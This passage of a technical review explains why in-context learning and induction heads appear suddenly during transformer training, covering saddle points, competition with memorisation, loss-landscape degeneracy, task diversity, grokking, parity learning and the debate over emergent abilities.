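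To study repetition separately, the researchers defined two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, and two of those four (the second A and the second E) are followed by the same token as before, so the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5.

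They then trained 60 small networks on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics and different values of the two quantities. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which they fitted as

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If one token in ten is a repeat, about 37% of the repeats need to have the same successor. If one in a hundred is a repeat, the figure rises to 89%. Networks below the boundary may have been unable to learn the circuit, or may still have been on a plateau when training ended.

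The boundary doesn't transfer directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. These values are far below the boundary, but induction heads still formed at that length. Repetition in natural text may be more useful than the same average amount in the artificial text because it is concentrated in names and set phrases instead of spread evenly over all tokens.

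In another experiment on natural text, Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the induction score rise more steeply but had no clear effect on when the rise began. The toy models predict that more repetition makes the rise begin earlier. The estimated effect was in that direction, and the experiment tested so few settings that it could easily have missed a real one.

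### Transplanting attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the network that is late, which a formula for the timing doesn't identify. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random starts for each size. In one test, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it has to supply.

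Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on their random start. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but at very different times. In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints. An all-or-nothing score can't have created this jump, because probability is continuous. However, the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, so the jump is sudden only in the sense that it happened within about 2 billion tokens.

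To find the cause, the researchers took one head's attention pattern from just after the jump and imposed it on the checkpoint just before, leaving all the other weights unchanged. They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose. According to their post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), transplanting the patterns of two heads recovered most of the jump in copying. One head attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy, as in an induction head. In the paper, they transplant the patterns of up to 16 heads and find that the effect is spread over several of them.

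This result is good evidence that attention was the last missing part for that prompt. The rest of the network could already use the right attention pattern, whereas in the matrix-completion network of Gopalani and colleagues, finished attention was useless when inserted well before the drop. But the transplant here went into a checkpoint taken just before the jump, when the other parts may also have been nearly finished. The result also doesn't explain why attention took so long, since a saddle, a shallow slope or a noisy gradient could all have delayed it.

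The jump is also a different event from the one Olsson and colleagues observed. According to Aoyama and colleagues' equation, induction heads start to form in Pythia models after about 390 of 143,000 updates, long before this model could copy the numbers. Even small models learned early in training to complete a repeated word, which is a simpler task. Performance on different prompts of the copying task jumped at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts could improve gradually. The prompts' sets of 16 top heads also shared only about 23% of their members, compared with 5% by chance.

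### Tasks with a known attention pattern

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks where the pattern is known. In the linear-map task, the network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, and the choice of bits is fixed throughout training. The loss fell in steps, and each step came from learning one output bit. At one of these steps, two heads switched together from attending nearly uniformly to attending to the correct three bits.

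The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs. The researchers compare learning to a search, since there are 560 ways to choose three of 16 bits but 12,870 ways to choose eight. A weak gradient may also make the task harder, because no smaller group of the chosen bits gives any information about their parity. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions, a network that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps solved the eight-bit version in under 1,000.

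A network can store the linear map in its weights because the map never changes. The cellular-automaton task, by contrast, requires in-context learning. Each sequence shows a row of coloured cells changing over 16 time steps. One of 256 rules determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and the network has to infer the rule from the earlier rows.

Longer rows made the plateau longer, although the three relevant cells stayed the same. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Raising the attention scores of the relevant cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. The number of rules hardly affected the plateau, so inferring the rule was apparently not the slow part. However, longer rows also meant fewer sequences per update, because the researchers kept the number of tokens fixed.

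Adding steps to a very short sequence shortened the plateau by giving the network more evidence about the rule. Adding steps to longer sequences made the plateau longer. Aoyama and colleagues propose the same trade-off for text.

In both tasks, networks with more heads reached a lower loss. Baherwani and colleagues think that each head searches for the pattern separately, which would explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier. This explanation can't be complete for induction heads, because Aoyama and colleagues measured the best head in each of their networks, which had from 16 to several hundred heads, and the larger networks had no detectable advantage.

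### In-context learning without the jump

All these experiments concern copying or simple rules. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) asked whether other in-context learning depends on the same transition. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. They trained one normally and the other with a method they call HAPAX, which removes a token from the loss whenever it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the context. If "the Dursleys" appears twice, for example, the second "Dursleys" is left out of the loss. HAPAX removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

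They then tested the models on 34 tasks in which copying generally can't produce the answer, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded it.

| Measurement | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
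| Heads that reach an induction score above 80% | 12 | 1 |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Removing the same number of tokens at random left copying accuracy at 93.5%, so the loss of copying depended on which tokens were removed. The HAPAX model developed its few induction-like heads gradually, but it learned the other tasks at about the same time as the normal model.

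Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. It jumped in the normal model, as expected, but the jump disappeared when they used only tokens that copying couldn't predict. The sudden improvement reported in 2022 therefore seems to be mostly an improvement in copying, and explaining why induction heads form late would not explain in-context learning in general.

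The evidence is limited because accuracy was low on many tasks and the main comparison used one random start, though two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Some copying ability also remained. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also removed near-repeats, reduced copying further but lowered average accuracy on the 34 tasks to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. This version removed more than half of the tokens from the loss, so the model may have had too little to learn from.

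HAPAX is also a poor test of the saddle-point explanation itself, because it penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. Every token that still counts towards the loss completes a new pair, so copying the earlier continuation is always wrong, and training pushes against induction. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with two in the normal model. A missing jump under these conditions is weak evidence about why the jump normally occurs.

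A smaller experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence about how the circuit starts. The researchers took the output of an early layer with a working previous-token head and inserted it into the untrained network. The highest induction score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest induction heads at the end of normal training. So some heads seem to start with a slight advantage that training amplifies, as happened with the unused heads in Zhang and colleagues' regression models.

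### What the theorems leave out

Barez and colleagues write that the link between the specialisation of attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is "not yet fully established in realistic transformers". Several features of real models make this link hard to establish.

Depth is one reason the explanation may not hold in language models. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Transformer layers also add their output to the residual stream instead of only passing it to the next layer. Signals can therefore bypass a layer that has learned nothing, so extra layers need not add factors to the product of weights that the explanation relies on.

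Rawal and DeWeese's proof also relies on small weights keeping the signals small. Language models typically undo this with normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. But if a previous-token head adds only a small signal to a large vector, that signal is still small relative to the rest of the vector after rescaling.

Language models train on mixed data, so parts of the circuit can develop for reasons other than copying. Şahin and colleagues point out that previous-token heads also help a model join word fragments into words. These heads, which form the first layer of the induction circuit, could therefore be in place before copying gives them any gradient, which would shorten the delay. A theory would also have to describe a loss that is nearly flat for one circuit while the rest of the network keeps changing, and account for how Adam rescales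 steps.

The theorems with the longest delays require very small starting weights. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports experiments on GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion parameters, but its theory covers one layer with one head and assumes that the starting weights are much smaller than 1. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the plateaus disappeared when the starting weights were large enough. It is unknown where the starting weights of ordinary language models fall between these extremes.

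### Has anyone measured a saddle directly?

Nobody appears to have identified a saddle point in a language model when induction heads form. To do so, researchers would need to find a very small gradient in the weights that make up the circuit, and a downhill direction that training then follows.

Measurements of curvature come closest to testing the explanation in language models. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) estimates the Hessian throughout training and finds negative curvature, though it is small compared with the largest positive curvature. A strict saddle has negative curvature, but a steep slope can too, and the paper doesn't link its measurements to induction heads.

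Other work tracks sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses this definition, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a substitute that takes less compute to calculate for large models. Sharpness measures curvature only in the direction that curves upwards most strongly, so it can't reveal a saddle. Even the full Hessian might not be enough to identify a degenerate saddle, which has no negative curvature. Researchers have measured degeneracy in a small language model by other means, but a degenerate region of the loss surface need not be a saddle.

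## What else could make in-context learning appear suddenly?

A saddle point or a shallow slope can explain why a circuit takes a long time to start growing, but not why some networks memorise instead or why in-context learning can disappear after more training. Other accounts are based on competition between strategies, the flatness of the loss surface around different solutions, or the number of tasks in the training data. They mostly complement the saddle-point explanation, and the competition account depends on a slow start of the same kind.

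### A race against memorisation

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on a fixed collection of *K* items, each a random vector with one of two labels. Every sequence contained 100 items with their labels, followed by one of those items again without its label. Each item shares a token with its label, so a single attention layer can find the matching item and copy the label. The labels never change, so the network can also store them in its feed-forward block.

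The network memorised its training items and couldn't label new ones when there were far fewer than 10,000 of them, but with far more, it learned to label new items from context, and its accuracy jumped during training. Near 10,000 items, in about 250 runs with different random starts, most networks either learned to use context fairly early or never did.

One might guess that the network runs out of room to memorise. But when Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward block separately, it could memorise collections of 500 to 50,000 items if it had enough time. They propose instead that the two strategies race each other. In their simplified model, the feed-forward block and the attention head each produce a score for the label, and the network adds the scores. The head has two trainable numbers, a matching strength β and a weight *w* on the labels it collects. With *N* items in the context,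 early training follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\,(e^{\beta} - c_2 w), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Here *c* is the average probability that the feed-forward block gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. At the start *c* is about ½, and it falls towards zero as the block memorises. Both equations contain *c*, so memorisation removes the error that the attention head would otherwise learn from. If the block finishes memorising first, the in-context circuit never forms.

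When the items are new in every sequence, *c* stays near ½. Apart from the $c_2 w$ term, the equations then match those for *m* and *p* in Muşat and colleagues' model, with 2*N* in place of 2*N*². Nguyen and Reddy therefore estimate a wait of about 2.5*N*, or 250 units of time for 100 items. In their transformer, the median wait over about 100 random starts for each length also grew in proportion to *N*.

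The theory also predicts how the threshold in $K$ grows with $N$. The total signal that the head receives before memorisation is complete grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$, an exponent that Nguyen and Reddy measured on the feed-forward block alone. The head learns in time if this total exceeds the $2.5N$ it needs. The threshold should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent was 1.41. This strongly supports the race explanation, because a limit on memory gives no obvious reason for that exponent.

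Small differences in the starting value of β can decide the outcome. The wait is proportional to $e^{-\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is that starting value, so starting at −0.2 instead of 0.2 makes the wait about 1.5 times as long.

The race needs a slow start, but this doesn't have to come from a saddle. At *w* = β = 0 the loss has a slope of *c*/*N* in *w*, so the origin is not a saddle. The slope exists because the repeated item is slightly more likely to have whichever label is more common in the context. Nguyen and Reddy removed this clue by giving every sequence equal numbers of both labels. The part of the loss that depends on attention is then about −(*c*/*N*)*w*β near the origin, which has the same form as −*ab* in the two-factor model and makes the origin a saddle. With equal labels, many more runs failed to learn in context, and the threshold rose considerably. A saddle can therefore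 affect which strategy wins as well as how long the plateau lasts.

### How in-context learning can fade

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning can disappear after it has formed. The remaining error is small by then, so memorisation continues very slowly. Weight decay keeps shrinking *w*, and only the remaining error pushes it back up. Once the feed-forward block has memorised enough, the error is too small to offset the decay. In their transformer, in-context learning disappeared only when they applied stronger decay to the attention head than to the feed-forward block.

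In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated relationship between the strategies. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, each with a permanent label. Every sequence showed two labelled characters and then a new drawing from one of the two classes. The network learned to use the character-label pairs in the context, but later stopped doing so.

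To test whether the network was learning from context or relying on its weights, the researchers swapped the labels in some test sequences. Suppose training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, and the test shows X with 25, Y with 24, and then X again. A network that learns from context answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the balance shifted from answers based on context to answers based on weights.

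Yet the network had barely learned to predict a character's label when that label was missing from the context. It used its stored associations only to choose between the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

Both strategies use the same second layer, which attends to a label and copies it, but the first layer changes. Its heads attend to the previous token while the network learns from context, and later each token mostly attends to itself. Singh and colleagues checked this by exchanging layers between snapshots of one run. Putting the final second layer into earlier snapshots hardly changed their behaviour, except during the initial flat stretch. Later snapshots given an early first layer still showed the early behaviour.

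They conclude that the strategies cooperate as well as compete. In their set-up, in-context learning doesn't emerge quickly by itself, but the slow growth of the other strategy helps it by training the shared second layer. The earlier clamping experiments, in which a finished copying step shortened the plateau, also support this conclusion.

This conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the two circuits are independent. The difference may come from the architecture, because their network could memorise in a feed-forward block, which this network lacked. The data also matter, since in-context learning no longer faded when Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for the query and the matching character in the context.

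### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition by comparing transformers with two ideal predictors, without looking at the weights. The memorising predictor has a list of the *K* training tasks and identifies which of them fit the context. The generalising predictor allows for any task in the wider family from which the list came.

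The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training data but is more complex, because it has to contain the whole list. After *t* training steps, Wurgaft and colleagues set the log-odds in its favour at

$$\eta = \gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here Δ*L* is its advantage in average loss and Δ*C* is its extra complexity. The researchers estimate each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of its code and data. The formula has three fitted numbers: α, γ and an exponent inside Δ*C*. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + $e^{-\eta}$) on the memorising one.

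This simple mixture closely matched real transformers in linear regression, in a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, and in a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. The loss term grows with training and eventually favours memorising. The switch comes at

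$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity Δ*C* would make the switch come four times later. Adding tasks raises Δ*C* and shrinks Δ*L*, so the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks. The results of the urn experiments fit this prediction, although the last two switches didn't happen when the formula predicted.

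The formula is not a rival explanation of the first plateau, because Wurgaft and colleagues leave out the earliest part of training, when a network may still give the same answer whatever the context. They also predict a switch from generalising to memorising, the opposite of a sudden gain in in-context learning.

### Degenerate loss landscapes

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, also weighs fit against complexity, but it measures complexity from the shape of the loss surface. A solution is degenerate if some changes to the weights leave its loss the same. In the two-factor model, for example, every point with *ab* = 1 fits the target perfectly, so the weights could slide along that curve without any effect. (A degenerate saddle is something else, because that term describes how the loss falls away from a point.)

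The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how degenerate a minimum of the loss is. Around the minimum is a region of weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights work almost equally well.

| Loss near the minimum | Shape of the low-loss region | λ | If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the region becomes |
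|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | Disc | 1 | 100 times smaller |
| ½(1 − *ab*)² | Band along the curve *ab* = 1 | ½ | 10 times smaller |
| *a*⁴, with one weight | Interval | ¼ | About 3 times smaller |

Bayesian statistics gives each region of weights a probability based on the data. With *n* training examples, the most probable region is the one with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

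$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where *L* is the loss at the region's minimum. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than solution A, but its λ is higher by 10. B then has the lower free energy only when 0.01*n* exceeds 10 ln *n*, which happens above about 9,100 examples. At 5,000 examples the formula still favours A by 35 units, a factor of $e^{35}$ in probability. The preferred solution therefore changes abruptly as data accumulate.

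This transition differs from gradient descent leaving a saddle. The Bayesian calculation compares whole regions regardless of the path between them, so it can favour a new region even if a high barrier separates it from the old one. Gradient descent has to move through the weights step by step, so its delay depends on the slopes along the way. The Bayesian transition also occurs as the number of examples, *n*, grows, rather than the number of training steps. Starting weights determine how long gradient descent takes to escape a saddle, but they don't appear in the two main terms of the free energy.

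Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the Bayesian picture as an analogy for ordinary training. They tracked λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and in a regression transformer with about 50,000. They estimated it by moving the weights randomly near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They divided training at the points where λ briefly levelled off, then checked what else had changed between those points.

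| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common longer phrases |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict zero whatever the context |
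| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000, in two stages | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights go to zero |

Each model also had a final stage in which the researchers found no important change. Other training runs gave similar divisions.

The agreement is informative because the researchers drew the boundaries from λ without using measurements of attention or behaviour. In the regression model, standard Hessian-based measures of curvature didn't show these boundaries clearly. In the language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention patterns showed the circuit.

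There is weaker evidence that degeneracy causes the changes. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, and a network may not be near one during training. λ also fell in the language model's third stage and in the two late regression stages. If a solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the formula favours it at every *n*, so the two main terms can't explain why training reached it late. Hoogland and colleagues accept that smaller terms may matter.

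A later version of the paper replaces "Drives" in the title with "and", which fits the evidence better. It calls the results preliminary evidence of a link and leaves causation to future work. Degeneracy and saddles could both be involved, since a network might reach a degenerate region by escaping from a saddle. A change in λ alone doesn't show how the network got there.

### The number of training tasks

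In-context learning can also appear suddenly on a plot where each point is a separately trained network. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers on noisy linear regression in eight dimensions. They drew the rule for each sequence from a fixed list instead of generating a new one every time.

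Suppose the list contains only *y* = 2*x* and *y* = −*x*, and the examples in a test prompt follow *y* = 3*x*. A memorising network settles on 2*x*, the closest rule on the list, however many examples it gets. The alternative, ridge regression, is a form of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Its estimate approaches 3*x* as the number of examples grows.

The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. With the number of rules held fixed, more training data made the network behave more like the memorising predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or more training steps.

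More training moved the networks below the threshold further from ridge regression. If the jump on the plot appeared only because these networks were still on a plateau, more training should have brought them closer. Smaller networks with up to 1,024 rules came closest to ridge regression partway through training, then drifted towards memorising. The turning point came later with more rules, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number.

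The threshold may still depend on training time in a weaker sense. Raventós and colleagues say that networks above it move only towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, because in their urn task even networks trained on many tasks drifted towards memorising, though very slowly. If the same happens in regression, the threshold separates networks that have begun to memorise from those that would need much more training to do so.

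Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, show that a threshold can exist without any training dynamics at all. Their linear attention layer is simple enough that a formula gives its best weights directly, so the model has no plateau and no saddle to escape. They measure the gap between its error on new rules and its error on the rules from training. For inputs with *d* dimensions, *k* training rules, no noise, very long prompts and plentiful data, the gap is

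$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} 1 - k/d & \text{if } k < d \\ 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 100 dimensions, the gap is 0.5 for 50 rules, 0.1 for 90 and zero from 100 upwards. It has a sharp corner at *k* = *d* but no jump. With shorter prompts, the corner becomes a smooth bend. Part of the derivation is heuristic, though simulations agree with it.

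Lu and colleagues set out to explain the findings of Raventós and colleagues, but their formula gives a much lower threshold. With eight dimensions, it predicts a threshold of eight rules, compared with more than 16,000 in the transformers. A single linear layer probably can't memorise a long list of rules as well as an eight-layer transformer can, so memorisation competes much less with in-context learning. The theory shows that a threshold in the number of rules can occur without a plateau, but it doesn't predict where the threshold lies in a real transformer.

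### Where the accounts predict different results

Making memorisation impossible should remove any delay caused by competition with memorisation. When Nguyen and Reddy drew new items at every training step, in-context learning still took a long time to appear, and the delay grew with context length. Zhang and colleagues' linear regression models also had plateaus, even though every sequence used a new rule. Competition therefore isn't necessary for the delay, though it can determine whether in-context learning appears and whether it lasts.

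If training starts near a saddle, shrinking the attention layers' starting weights should also give memorisation more time to develop before in-context learning begins, so in-context learning should need more training tasks. The Bayesian formula predicts little change in either the plateau or the number of tasks needed. A researcher could test both predictions by shrinking only the attention layers' starting weights and repeating the training with different numbers of tasks.

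Training for longer on a fixed set of sequences would distinguish the Bayesian account from the others. The preferred region wouldn't change, because *n* stays the same, but gradient descent would have more time to leave a saddle.

In Aoyama and colleagues' language models, doubling the batch size reduced the number of updates before induction heads formed by 23%. The reduction would be 50% if only the number of examples mattered, and zero under gradient flow.

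## How does this compare with other sudden gains in capability?

Sudden gains also occur in tasks unrelated to in-context learning. A saddle point or a shallow slope can directly explain such a gain if the training loss stays flat and then drops. In other well-known cases, the training loss is already close to zero when the gain comes, or it falls smoothly while a test score jumps.

### Grokking

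In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out from the equations how the numbers relate. It trained on half of all possible equations and was tested on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all the training equations right. On the test equations it showed little improvement before step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to become almost perfect. Grokking is this late jump in test accuracy, long after the network has fitted its training data.

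The jump looks most abrupt on a logarithmic time axis, because the rise in test accuracy takes up most of the million steps. The delay before the jump depends strongly on the amount of data. Removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the network trained on 25–30% of the equations in a task about combining permutations. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together.

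Once a network has fitted its training data, training is slow for a different reason than at a saddle. The errors are small and the network is close to a minimum of the training loss, although it still does badly on new examples. On an in-context learning plateau, the errors are large but produce almost no useful gradient.

Grokking also requires repeated training examples. In most of the in-context learning experiments described so far, the researchers drew new sequences at every step (online training), so the network had no fixed set of examples to fit first. Its training and test losses were therefore essentially the same quantity, and one couldn't fall long before the other.

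### From fixed to changing features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain what happens during the delay. At first the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The entries of $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ act as features of the input *x*. In this "lazy" phase, the features stay nearly fixed, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. In the later "rich" phase, the features themselves change.

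In the two-factor model, the scale of the output, α, determines how much the features change. Suppose the output is α(*ab* − 1), both factors start at 1 and the target is 1. If α is 100, each factor only has to grow to 1.005 to fit the target, so the features hardly change. If α is 1, each factor has to grow to 1.41.

In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a fixed set of examples of the function *y* = ½(β·*x*)², where β is a hidden direction in *D* dimensions. If the network keeps its starting features, it needs roughly *D*²/(2ε) examples to generalise, where ε measures how well those features suit quadratic functions. A network that changes its features needs only on the order of *D* examples. For *D* = 100 and ε = 0.5, the requirement falls from about 10,000 examples to hundreds. With a training set between these two sizes, a network can fit its examples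 using poor features and generalise later by finding β.

The learning curves followed this pattern. The network first used a largely linear function of the input, although the target has no linear part, and its test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its weights began to line up with β and the test loss fell.

Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering α far enough eliminated it. Changing α also controlled grokking on images of handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. Larger starting weights also lengthened the delay, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that they shortened the plateau in linear attention. The effect of starting weights can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of delay.

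Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer another explanation, based on the overall size of the weights. If we plot loss against weight size, the training loss typically looks like an L and the test loss like a U. So a network with very large weights can fit its training data while its test loss is still high, and generalises only once its weights have shrunk. But Kumar and colleagues found grokking in networks that were trained without weight decay and whose weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

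*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) allows for both ideas. Training first moves quickly to the lazy solution and then more slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase.

Changing features can't explain every case, though. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed.

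### Hidden progress in parity learning

Parity learning is closer to the in-context learning plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues gave networks *n* random inputs, each +1 or −1, and trained them to output the product of *k* of the inputs, without specifying which ones. The networks saw new examples at every step, so they couldn't do well by memorising. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of inputs, and a guess that gets only two of the three right is no better than chance. In almost all the architectures tested, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply.

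The network might simply be searching at random until it finds the right set. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this:

- A random search is most likely to succeed on its first attempt, and some runs should get lucky early. In a million runs, none did.
- The timing depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which random examples the network saw.
- Wider networks would amount to more searches in parallel, but beyond a certain width they learned no faster.

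The last result is also a reason for caution about Baherwani and colleagues' suggestion that each attention head searches for the right pattern separately.

Barak and colleagues show instead that the right inputs can be identified from the gradient at the start of training. Take one neuron that adds up 51 inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and training rewards agreement between the output and the label. If the label is the product of two inputs, the average gradient is about 0.056 for those two weights and 0.0011 for each of the others. If it is the product of four inputs, the figures are 0.0011 and 0.00007. The starting point is therefore not a saddle, but the gradient for the right weights becomes much smaller as the number of inputs in the product grows.

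To follow a whole training run, they analysed a simpler network that splits the inputs into *k* groups, computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. Each group contains one relevant input. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant weights stay equal and follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}$$

while the other weights have no average gradient. This is how *k* equal factors grow near zero in the product model. With four groups of 100 inputs, each relevant weight has grown from 1 to nearly 5 by the time accuracy reaches 51%. About 96% of the time needed for perfect accuracy has then passed. The growth has little effect on accuracy before this point because the other 99 inputs in each group add so much noise. Barak and colleagues prove that, for *k* of at least 3, the share of time spent near chance approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

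In ordinary networks, the measure of progress was the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose gradually during the plateau, and it behaved differently when the labels were random noise. The proof for an ordinary two-layer network is less informative about the plateau, because it assumes batches so large that a single step reveals the relevant inputs. Some wide networks with polynomial activation functions had no plateau, which suggests that the delay depends on the parametrisation as well as the task.

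The same task can also produce grokking. When Barak and colleagues trained networks with weight decay on a small fixed set of examples, the networks first memorised the examples and only later learned the rule.

### Jumps with model size

The best-known claims about sudden gains in language models concern model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

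Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token, in nats | Chance of getting all ten right |
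|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The first column rises in equal steps, but the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. Improving from 0.80 to 0.95 per token raises the score from 0.11 to 0.60. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models got progressively more digits right in addition problems, even where their all-or-nothing scores had seemed to jump.

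This objection doesn't apply to a sudden fall in the loss, because the loss reflects even small improvements in the probability of each correct token and has no threshold that could make steady progress look like a jump.

A logarithmic time axis can still make learning appear to have a plateau when it has none. The single-weight model has no plateau, but its loss looks flat at first on such an axis and then falls. The model goes from 10% to 90% of its target between times 0.1 and 2.3, a 22-fold increase in training time. The three-factor model covers the same range between times 98 and 100, which is abrupt on both linear and logarithmic axes.

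Later work has found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. This is a real discontinuity with size, but it comes from a limit on what a network can compute, whereas a saddle makes training take longer to find a solution. The two-layer requirement for induction heads is a similar limit.

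Random starting weights can also produce a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others persist. For example, some models of a given size can have an ability while others lack it, depending on their random starting weights. Baherwani and colleagues' 2026 results fit this description, since only some of their smaller models learned the copying task. A plot with one model per size would show a jump wherever a run happened to succeed, but training many models at each size could show the share of successful runs rising gradually.

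As of 2026, the evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for some jumps but not all. Some of the other jumps may come from plateaus that hadn't ended when training stopped.

### Many skills with different delays

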